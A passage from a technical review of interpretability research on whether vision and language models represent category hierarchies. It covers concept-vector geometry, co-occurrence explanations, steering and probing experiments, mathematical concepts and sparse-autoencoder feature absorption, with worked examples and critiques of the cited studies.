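Training photographs can also lead a network to group things by a relation unrelated to a category hierarchy. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, used pictures of six animals and the six settings where they usually appear, such as polar bears and ice, or gorillas and jungle. The animals had neutral backgrounds, so a picture of a polar bear contained no visible ice.

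In fMRI data from 19 people, most visual areas beyond early visual cortex separated animals from scenes. Similarity between an animal and its usual setting appeared only in frontal and parietal areas. Four image classifiers also separated animals from scenes in their middle layers. In their final layers, however, the best predictor of similarity was whether an animal and a setting belong together, so the representation of the polar bear was close to that of the ice.

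To find out where this association came from, the researchers trained more networks on pictures in which they controlled how consistently each kind of object appeared with one kind of background. The correlation between the final grouping and the usual pairs of animals and settings was 0.01 with no consistent pairing, 0.20 with 58% consistency, and 0.32 with complete consistency. These are transformed correlations, but the difference is negligible at this size. The experiment had only five networks in each condition, but the trend was clear, and it shows that the association depends on the training pictures.

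The final layers of these classifiers, which are closer to the output, are organised largely by where things are found. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers might instead conclude that the classifiers place polar bears under *animal*. A claim that a network represents a hierarchy should therefore specify the layer, and a test of that claim should include pairs of things that often appear together but belong to different categories.

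### Which levels do vision models miss?

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with people at different levels of abstraction. Participants saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The two pictures with the most similar activation vectors were paired, and the third was taken as the network's choice. Some sets contained pictures from broadly different categories, some contained pictures from a single category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

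The table gives the percentage of sets for which each network's choice matched the one most people made. Guessing would give 33%. The table also gives the results after Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the networks further to match human judgments.

| Judgment | Original networks | After further training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
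| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a boundary between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

At boundaries between categories, classifiers trained with labels and networks trained to match pictures with captions came close to the level of agreement between people, but a network trained to write captions reached only 70%. The original networks did worst with broad categories, where one classifier was barely better than guessing. Most also had trouble with distinctions within a category. Two language models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, although newer models have since replaced both.

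This pattern makes sense because training penalises a classifier for confusing a lizard with a lettuce but does not require it to place lizards closer to dogs than to lettuces. In one of the original networks, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Such a network can accurately distinguish lizards from other categories without nesting *lizard* within *animal*. It may still have an overall division between animate and inanimate things, like the one among the expert modules, if most animals fall on the correct side.

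For the further training, the researchers fitted one large model to human judgments, used it to label many new sets of ImageNet pictures, and trained the other networks to match those labels. In the networks' representations, pictures from the same narrow category moved closer together, those from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. For example, lizards moved towards other animals. In 32 of 40 tests, the networks also became better at learning a new category from a single example.

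The improvement suggests that a more human-like arrangement is useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the networks use a hierarchy. Training changed many weights at once, so some other change could have caused the improvement. A stronger test would be to train a second set of networks in the same way on an equally detailed but incorrect hierarchy, such as one that groups lizards with plants, and compare the two sets.

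The hierarchy in the retrained networks also came from people, so it can't show that networks discover one by themselves. Because the odd-one-out task depends only on distances, even perfect agreement with people wouldn't test whether the networks represent which category includes which.

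## Hierarchical geometry in language models

Language models handle words for categories at every level, from *poodle* to *animal*, so researchers can look for relations between the categories themselves as well as distances between examples. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that the vector for a broader category is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category within it. Unlike distance, this relation can change when the two categories are swapped, so it could in principle reveal which category includes the other. But the right angle also appears when unrelated vectors are averaged, or when the similarity between words simply decreases with their distance in WordNet.

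### The predicted right angle

To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model turns the text so far into a context vector. It also has an unembedding vector for every token it can produce. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more probable the token. Park and colleagues analysed the unembedding vectors, so their results concern the model's last step, not the layers before it.

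They began by requiring that adding the vector for *animal* to the context vector make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If it favoured mammals, the vector would represent a mixture of *animal* and *mammal*. The relative odds of two words stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with the added vector. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the *animal* vector, so "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals.

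For example, the vector for *animal* might be (1, 0, 0), with *mammal* at (1, 2, 0) and *bird* at (1, 0, 2). Both narrower categories contain the *animal* vector and add something perpendicular to it. In general, if *p* is the parent's vector and *c* is the child's, the prediction is:

cos(c − p, p) = 0

Park and colleagues prove that this follows from their definition, if vectors that meet it exist. The order of the two categories matters. In the example, *mammal* minus *animal* is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to *animal*, but *animal* minus *mammal* has a cosine of −0.89 with *mammal*.

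### Whitening and the estimator

Angles between raw unembedding vectors are partly arbitrary. If someone doubled the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halved the first coordinate of every context vector, the model would make exactly the same predictions, but the angles between words would change. Park and colleagues therefore whiten the vectors first. They subtract the average vector and rescale the rest so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction:

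g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the raw unembedding vector of token *y*, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. In earlier work, three of the same researchers argued that this step should give perpendicular directions to independent properties, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. When they only centred the vectors, the predicted right angles disappeared.

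The next step is to find a vector for each category. The simplest choice is *m*, the average whitened vector of all the words that WordNet places under the category. Park's estimator also considers how much those words vary, and gives less weight to directions in which they disagree:

u = C⁻¹m / |C⁻¹m|, concept vector = (u · m) × u

*C* is the covariance matrix of the category's own words. Suppose the words' average is (1, 1) and their variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The concept vector is then about (0.29, 1.18), which lies mainly along the second coordinate. If the variances were equal, the concept vector would equal the average.

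Some categories have only about 50 words, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions. The researchers therefore used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards equal variances, which brings the concept vector closer to the average. When they used the plain average instead, the projections of words from the same category varied more.

### Results in Gemma and LLaMA

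The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small language model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

They first estimated each concept vector from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The unseen members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the unseen members also scored about 0. This is good evidence that the words in most of these categories share a direction, which supports distinguishability but not yet hierarchy.

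They then calculated cos(c − p, p) for each category and its parent. They compared the result with two baselines, one that replaced the parent with a random category and one that shuffled the unembedding vectors. They also repeated the test with an independent 70% sample of words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words.

| Vectors | All words | Independent 70% samples |
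|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Real vectors, random parent | Well below 0 | Well below 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Results for verbs were similar, as were those for nouns in a larger model, LLaMA-3 8B.

### Why an average is perpendicular to its parts

The shuffled vectors pass the test when the researchers use all the words, even though shuffling removes any connection between a word's vector and its meaning. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a parent category contains four words whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they have nothing in common. Their average, *p*, has a squared length of 1/4, and each word's dot product with *p* is also 1/4. For any one of the four words, *c*:

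(c − p) · p = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0

The right angle is exact. An unrelated word, *u*, that is perpendicular to all four words has a dot product of 0 with *p*, so (*u* − *p*) · *p* = −1/4. Dividing by the lengths of *u* − *p* (√1.25) and *p* (1/2) gives a cosine of −0.45. With *k* words instead of four, the two cosines are 0 and −1/√(*k* + 1).

A random parent therefore produces a negative cosine even when none of the categories means anything, because the measure subtracts *p* from a vector that doesn't contain it. Park's random-parent baseline shows that a child's vector contains its true parent's vector, but averaging alone would produce this result. Reversing the test doesn't solve the problem. When *c* is one of the four unrelated words, cos(p − c, c) is −0.87, which seems to show that one category includes the other but only reflects which average covers more words.

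Park and colleagues recognised the averaging effect, derived it in an appendix, and addressed it with the test that uses independent samples. Suppose a parent has 250 unrelated words, including all 100 of a child's. Samples of 70% contain 175 and 70 words, with about 49 in common. The child's average now includes words that are missing from the parent's, and the cosine falls to −0.21. This is close to the −0.2 they found with shuffled vectors, so averaging explains that baseline well, but it doesn't explain why the real vectors stayed near 0.

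The real vectors differ because words in the same category have something in common. If the 250 vectors also shared a component with a tenth of the squared length of each word's own part, the cosine would be only −0.05. But the child in this calculation is any 100 of the parent's words, so an arbitrary list of animals would pass the test as a "child" of *animal* almost as well as *mammal* does. The independent samples are good evidence that the parent's words are alike, but they don't show that the child's words form a category of their own. Arbitrary lists drawn from within each parent would be a useful third baseline.

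Another of Park's results gives better evidence of structure below the parent level. Sibling categories such as *bird* and *mammal* had clearly similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Averaging can't explain the similarity, because siblings usually share few words.

### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the same method on categories that should have no hierarchy. One "category" contained words such as *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. The plots showed the same right angles as those for animals. The right angles also appeared when random vectors replaced the trained unembedding vectors.

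The post's worked example has six tokens and two invented categories, "bleggs" and "rubes". It represents *blegg* as the sum of the vectors for the three blegg tokens. This is a mistake, because the dot product of (c − p) and *p* is then 1 − 3 = −2, and the argument needs it to be 0. Using the average instead of the sum gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

In another test, words for joy were centred on zero along the *sadness* direction, although the post predicted negative values for opposites. This result is weak as evidence against Park and colleagues, because their theory predicts zero for every word outside a category, including its opposites. A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made a similar point about the nonsense plots, commenting that the words that define the narrower category also help to define the broader one, so they are bound to score highly on both.

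The post concludes that the right angles follow trivially from whitening and high dimensionality. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so unrelated words are nearly perpendicular, as in the calculation with four words. This convincingly explains the plots and the results that used all the words, but not the whole study, since random vectors reproduce neither the similarity between siblings nor the cosines near 0 with independent samples.

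### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Siblings could have similar vectors simply because people mention birds and mammals in similar texts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, developed this idea into a mathematical theory. It applies to word2vec, a much simpler method than a language model, which gives words vectors according to how often they appear near each other. To a good approximation, these vectors come from a table with one number for each pair of words:

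M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

P₁₂ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P₁P₂ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. A pair scores 0 if its words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often.

The theory assumes that, ignoring random variation, a pair's score depends only on the number of links between the words in WordNet, and that the score is positive and falls with every extra link. Average scores from English Wikipedia fit this well, falling roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where *d* is the number of links. This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 at two links and 0.01 at four.

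For example, suppose *flower* and *tree* fall under *plant*, while *bird* and *fish* fall under *animal*. Words in the same pair are two links apart, and words in different pairs are four links apart. The eigenvectors, or principal patterns of variation, of the 4 × 4 table for these four words are shown below. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly its pattern contributes to the word vectors.

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
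|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words together | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The broad split comes before the narrow ones, even though the table contains only pairwise scores. Nava and Wyart prove that this happens in any symmetrical tree in which every category has two subcategories. By their first theorem, each eigenvector can either have the same value for all words at the same level, or contrast the two branches below one word and be zero everywhere else. By their second theorem, the strongest eigenvector is positive for every word, and among the main contrasts, those between broad branches are at least as strong as those between narrower ones.

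To test the theory, they kept 11,735 words with one clearly dominant sense and sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet. They compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of word2vec vectors calculated from Wikipedia and of Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors. Both matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did, even when the researchers shuffled words only within each tree. Only 21 WordNet categories had enough suitable words below them for 15-word trees, but 144 had enough for seven-word trees, and for most of these the match was still better than the baseline. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model.

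Nava and Wyart then made artificial vectors from the fitted curve and applied Park's estimator to them, with independent 70% samples. The value of cos(c − p, p) was close to but not exactly 0 for true parents, and well away from 0 for random parents. Nava and Wyart infer that the right angles in a language model need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

Only the rate at which the artificial vectors' similarity declines with distance came from Wikipedia. The distances came from WordNet, so the tree was already built in, and their description of the vectors as purely co-occurrence-driven is an overstatement. The experiment shows that vectors will pass Park's test if their similarity falls steadily with distance in the tree. Applying the estimator to the word2vec vectors calculated from real word counts would be a stronger test, because real counts are noisy and may not follow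 the tree closely enough to pass.

The theory also weakens the idea that researchers can tell from the right angle which of two categories includes the other. The score for two words is the same in either order, like a distance in an RDM, and so is the number of links between them. In the artificial data, any information about the direction of inclusion must therefore come from the word lists that researchers use to calculate the concept vectors, where WordNet's list for *animal* contains everything on its list for *dog*.

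The theorems hold only approximately for real WordNet branches because those branches are irregular. The tests left out ambiguous words, which language models interpret from context. The theory also does not describe how language models train.

### Does the model use the geometry?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports a statistical origin, but it doesn't show that models make no use of this organisation. Everything a language model learns from text comes from the statistics of text, including the grammar it clearly relies on. If "Paris" and "France" have similar vectors because people write about them together, a model can still use that similarity to answer a question about Paris. But because co-occurrence can explain the geometry, its shape alone doesn't reveal its purpose, and finding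 out whether a model uses it requires interventions.

Park and colleagues calculated the vector that leads from *plant* to *animal* and added it to the context vector. On average, this raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13, while the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06. Two other pairs of categories gave similar results. However, the individual changes varied considerably. For reptiles and mammals, the standard deviation was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds between two particular words by more than three.

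The intervention also adds little to the geometric evidence. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text and does not involve any later processing. The researchers had also calculated the vectors from the same words they tested. The result confirms that the directions do what the definition requires at the model's output, but doesn't show that the model uses the concept *animal* earlier in its computation.

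### Linear maps from child to parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked inside the model instead. Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they took the model's activation vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and its vector for "Japan" at a later one. They measured how small changes in the first affect the second, and averaged over many examples to get a linear approximation:

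parent ≈ W × child + b

*W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. Running the map backwards turns the representation of a parent, such as Japan, into a concept vector that can be compared with the vectors of its children. The method is called linear hierarchical encoding.

The researchers tested four models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The training and test examples came from separate branches of each hierarchy. For places, the training examples came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test examples came from Asia and Africa. The researchers used only relations that the model already answered correctly.

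The table gives averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering means subtracting the original parent's vector and adding another parent's. It succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the original.

| Method | Correct parent identified | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's vectors | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 75% | 56% |

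Random directions of the same size succeeded in only 0.14% of cases, so the effect does not come simply from disturbing the model. Success only required the new parent to become more probable than the original one, so a third answer could still be more probable than both. The new parent was the top choice in 31% of cases after steering, up from 1% before.

Good decoding did not guarantee good steering. For organisms, the method identified the parent in 80% of cases in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded in only 12%. The model may not use the information that the method decodes, or the method may have found a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses. Steering success also dropped sharply when a map learned in one domain was applied in another, although decoding often still worked. This is evidence against the model using a single direction for "is a kind of" in every domain.

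Many of the relations linked a part to a whole rather than a kind to a broader category. Tokyo is part of Japan, just as a face is part of an animal. The relations among organisms are closer to a category hierarchy in Rosch's sense.

### Edits to a parent and their effect on ancestors

If a model relies on a hierarchy, changing an item's parent should also change its more distant ancestors, but only where the old and new branches differ. Sakata and colleagues tested this by steering only the direct parent, then asking the model about each ancestor separately. For example, moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave its continent as Asia, but moving it to France should change its continent to Europe.

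The table shows the results for places in Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" means the new answer became more probable than the original, and "kept" means the correct shared answer remained the top choice.

| Example of an edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Japan to Turkey | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| Japan to France | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

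In one case, steering the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco made Northern Africa more probable than Western Asia, and Africa more probable than Asia. Keeping the ancestors that should stay the same is not enough, because an edit that does nothing also keeps them. Simply averaging the children's vectors kept slightly more of these ancestors but changed far fewer of the answers that should have changed. Across all domains and edits, linear hierarchical encoding produced the required changes in 30–45% of cases, depending on the model.

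These effects are more coherent than a random disturbance would produce. But in the last row of the table, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%. If both figures cover the same cities, the continent changed without the country in at least 33% of them, so in those cases the continent can't have changed because the model first moved the city to a new country.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for France already contains what French places share with other European places. Moving from Japan to France would then add a European component directly, while moving from Japan to China would leave the Asian component in place. This explanation fits Park's geometry, in which a child's vector contains its parent's, but it also fits a model that has only learned which places people write about together. Sakata and colleagues likewise say their results do not establish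 step-by-step propagation through the ancestors.

The experiments therefore provide reasonable evidence that these models use directions that carry information about several levels at once, but much weaker evidence that they use the inclusion relation between the levels. Researchers could test for use of the inclusion relation with invented categories. Suppose a prompt states that blickets are a kind of reptile, and researchers then steer the model's representation of an animal towards *blicket*. If the model uses the inclusion relation, it should start to treat the animal as a reptile, or as a bird if the prompt instead states that blickets are a kind of bird. Neither link could come from co-occurrence in the training text, because the word would be new to the model.

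## Mathematical concepts: distance without direction

Definitions determine which mathematical concepts include which, whereas membership in a WordNet category can be a matter of judgment. For example, a group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, and an abelian group is a group in which the order of the elements being combined makes no difference, as in addition. Every abelian group is a group, but some groups are not abelian. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) used these exact relations to test whether a language model's concept vectors reveal which of two concepts includes the other. The vectors reflected how closely the concepts were related, but did not reliably show which was broader.

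### The inclusion graph and the texts

Gangloff listed 101 mathematical structures, such as *square*, *group* and *metric space*, and linked each one to the next more general structures. *Square* leads to *rectangle*, for example, and *rectangle* to *parallelogram*. A structure's ancestors are all the structures reached by following these links upward. The graph is not a tree, because 22 structures have several parents, just as every square is both a rectangle and a rhombus. The distance between two structures is the smallest number of links between them, ignoring the links' direction. The main test used 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors.

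Llama 3.1 8B generated up to 90 short texts about each concept. Although instructed not to name the concept, it did so in 38% of the texts. Four other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then processed the texts. For each concept, Gangloff averaged a model's activation vectors at the last token of each text and subtracted the average over all concepts, which gives a standard mean-difference concept vector.

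Gangloff also built vectors from word statistics, without using a language model's activations. Each text was represented as a list of weights for its words and two-word phrases, with more weight on terms that were frequent in that text but rare in others. Gangloff then used a standard method to compress each list to 512 numbers, so that texts with related vocabulary had similar lists.

Both kinds of vector distinguished texts about a concept from other texts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text about the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text about something else, so chance is 0.5. The models' vectors reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 in most layers, and the vectors from word statistics reached 0.98. Averaging over all the tokens in a text raised the models' AUC to 0.95–0.97, but the inclusion tests used only the last token, so they may have missed information from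 earlier in the texts.

### Containment and directionality

A text about squares is also, in a sense, about quadrilaterals. To measure this, Gangloff calculated a ratio for any two concepts *c* and *d*:

r(c → d) = average score of texts about c on d's vector / average score of texts about d on d's vector

The ratio is 1 if texts about *c* score as high as texts about *d*, and 0 if they score no higher than the average text.

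The containment test checks whether the ratio is higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at the same distance. *Square* and *quadrilateral* are three links apart, as are *parallelogram* and *triangle*. Every square is a quadrilateral, but no parallelogram is a triangle, so r(square → quadrilateral) should be higher than r(parallelogram → triangle). The containment AUC is the proportion of such comparisons in which the ancestor pair has the higher ratio.

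Matching the distances makes a large difference. Without matching, Gangloff's comparison of parents with unrelated structures gave an AUC of about 0.90. But parents are also a structure's closest neighbours, so the high AUC may reflect distance rather than hierarchy.

Directionality tests whether the ratio changes as expected when the two concepts are swapped. A text about quadrilaterals need not be about squares, so r(square → quadrilateral) should be higher than r(quadrilateral → square). The directionality score is the proportion of ancestor pairs where this holds, and chance is again 0.5.

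The numerator of this second measure is the dot product of the two concept vectors, which is the same in either order. Only the denominator, roughly the squared length of *d*'s vector, changes. If the vector for *quadrilateral* is (2, 0) and the vector for *square* is (2, 1), their dot product is 4, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1 from *square* to *quadrilateral* and 4/5 = 0.8 the other way, as predicted. If the *quadrilateral* vector were (3, 0), the ratios would be 0.67 and 1.2, and the pair would fail, although the angle between the vectors is the same. For vectors with a positive dot product, the test therefore measures only whether the narrower concept has the longer vector. It would miss any other effect that the direction of inclusion might have on the vectors.

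### Results

The table gives the scores at layer 16, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Source of the vectors | Directionality | Containment AUC |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

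Across all the models and layers tested, containment ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 and directionality from 0.54 to 0.59, and every interval included chance. Distance had a much clearer effect. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio for ancestor pairs fell from 0.42 at three links to 0.34 at four and 0.26 at five.

Word statistics showed the same decline with distance. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios predictable from word statistics, the remainder no longer fell with distance. The simplest explanation is that texts about related structures use similar words, which agrees with the co-occurrence theory of hierarchical geometry. Park's estimator did not reveal the direction of inclusion in these vectors either.

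The word "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. At each of the three distances, the average ratio was somewhat higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures (0.42 against 0.37 at three links), and all four models had directionality scores above 0.5. The agreement between models adds little evidence because they all processed the same texts, but the intervals are wide enough that they do not rule out a modest effect of inclusion. The use of generated texts is a smaller concern, since vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave similar results, though for only 26 concepts and 95 ancestor pairs.

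A related test was whether adding the same requirement to different definitions changes their vectors in the same way. For example, requiring that order make no difference turns a group into an abelian group and a ring into a commutative ring. Across 21 such pairs, with six kinds of requirement, the changes were barely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.06 for the same requirement and about 0.01 for different ones. Word statistics gave a higher alignment, at 0.17.

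### Measures that depend on order

As Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, point out, any symmetric measure, including ordinary distance, is "blind" to which of two concepts includes the other. The problem is not new. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, replaced distance with a penalty that depends on order:

penalty for "x is a kind of y" = sum of max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)² over all coordinates i

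If *dog* is (3, 2) and *animal* is (1, 1), the penalty for "a dog is an animal" is 0, while the penalty for "an animal is a dog" is 4 + 1 = 5. The squared distance is 5 either way. Vendrov and his colleagues trained vectors on WordNet using this penalty and correctly classified 90.6% of new pairs, compared with 84.2% for vectors trained with cosine distance. Cosine distance is symmetric, but it did so well because the false pairs contained a randomly chosen concept, so it could reject most of them as unrelated. If the false pairs had been true pairs reversed, it would have scored exactly 50%.

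These vectors contain the direction because their training required it. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) looked for direction in language models by training a probe whose score can change when two words are swapped. They used nouns from separate sentences and tested the probe on words left out of its training. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified *bird* as the broader term for *robin* and, with the order reversed, *robin* as the narrower term for *bird*. Llama 3.1 8B had the best result, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, after they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The task was difficult partly because the probe had to choose among seven relations, including "unrelated".

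Diera and Scherp got much better results with the same model when both words appeared in one sentence, such as "The word animal relates to dog". Their probe identified the broader-term relation with 88% accuracy, and with 81% when they reversed the words and the correct answer. The same reversal lowered accuracy on the narrower-term relation from 89% to 65%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the model computes much of the direction when it processes the two words together, and that a probe can recover little of it from the separate word vectors.

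### Near misses

Gangloff found a similar contrast in mathematics by testing whether models represent which objects belong to which structures. The informative cases are near misses, in which an object belongs to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself. For example, the six ways of rearranging three things form a group called S₃, which is not abelian because the order of two rearrangements can affect the result. "S₃ is an abelian group" is therefore false, even though S₃ is closely related to abelian groups.

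Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, using the activation vector at the end of each statement. The training data excluded statements about the structure used for testing. The probe's AUC for separating near misses from true statements was about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. The same kind of probe trained on word counts reached only 0.20, and one given information about the object but not the structure scored below chance.

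The models therefore had the information that the concept vectors lacked. But the probe tested whether an object belongs to a structure, not whether one structure includes another. A closer test would compare "every square is a rectangle" with "every rectangle is a square". The 18 objects were also well-known examples, so the models may have remembered the facts without using any hierarchy.

The ordinary concept vectors did badly on membership because they measured a text's topic. Texts about S₃ scored higher on the *abelian group* vector than texts about the integers (ℤ), although ℤ is an abelian group under addition and S₃ is not abelian. S₃ is the standard first example of a group in which the order of multiplication matters, so texts about it tend to discuss that property. The vectors also gave similar scores to "ℤ is a field" and "ℤ is not a field".

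Gangloff then built two other kinds of concept vector. The first was the difference between average activations for true and false statements of the form "x is a c". The second came from activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", before the model had reached the name of the structure. The table gives the AUC for separating members from non-members in the 32B model.

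| Material scored | Ordinary concept vector | Vector from statements | Vector from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the objects | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

A mean difference can therefore represent much of the membership relation if researchers choose suitable inputs. Gangloff changed the texts, the token position and the comparison group together, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The new vectors also failed on most of the hardest cases, which were texts about two objects, such as the integers and S₃. Neither vector reliably picked out the member of the structure in more than two of the six pairs. Six pairs are too few to show how general this failure is.

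### Directions that read and directions that write

Researchers often test a concept vector by steering the model with it and checking whether the model writes more about the concept. This worked only weakly for mathematical concepts. In the 32B model, the vectors had a measurable effect and left the text coherent only when they were about 0.15 to 0.55 times as long as a typical activation vector.

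Even in that range, the text changed little. When the 7B model wrote about one concept, adding the vector for its parent raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. On unrelated prompts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name almost never appeared. A language model that compared the texts did not detect the steering, although it often detected a single sentence about the parent that Gangloff had inserted. This experiment used only 12 parent–child pairs.

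To explain the weak effect, Gangloff compared each concept vector, which is used to detect the concept in a text, with a writing vector, the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts with one-token names, the median cosine between the two was 0.02 in the 7B model and 0.01 in the 32B model. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. At a cosine of 0.02, only a fiftieth of the concept vector's length lies along the writing direction, so it would have to be 50 times as strong as the writing vector to raise the name's probability as much. The text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths.

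Other studies have found that directions good for detection can be poor for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models. Mean-difference vectors detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.942, slightly better than counting words, at 0.914. For steering, the vectors scored 0.239 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model. Not every concept shows this gap. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the detecting and steering directions were nearly identical for the format of an answer but about 83 degrees apart for hallucination.

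For example, suppose that a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1, while background noise raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept moves activations along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept leaves unchanged.

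Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between a probe of this kind and the mean difference, while keeping the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did.

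If a concept vector fails to steer the model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the vector does not represent its concept. A vector that does make the model write a word may still be poor at detecting the concept. When Gangloff used such writing vectors to predict which concept the 7B model would name 64 tokens later in its reasoning, the AUC was only 0.59. Removing a concept's writing vector while the model wrote made the model 33 to 41 percentage points less likely to use the word than removing another concept's vector did, but the model still expressed the idea in other words.

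## Feature hierarchies found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so a hierarchy among them could in principle reveal how a network organises concepts that nobody thought to test. But SAE training favours leaving out a broad feature whenever a narrower one implies it. A missing or distorted hierarchy may therefore be due to the SAE rather than the network.

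### How SAE training leads to absorption

An SAE's encoder sets the strength of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths. A standard SAE learns by minimising this quantity:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The larger the penalty weight λ is, the fewer features the SAE uses. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input instead of using a penalty. Both kinds of SAE benefit from rebuilding the same vector with fewer features.

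*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first described how this affects hierarchies. Suppose again that 50 of 100 pictures show animals, and 20 of those 50 show dogs. The network represents a dog as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, *animal* and *dog*, and any other animal as *animal* alone. The table gives the feature strengths in two SAEs that both reconstruct every picture's vector perfectly.

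| Pictures | Animal feature | Dog feature | Animal feature with absorption | Dog feature with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 other animals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 without animals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total strength | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

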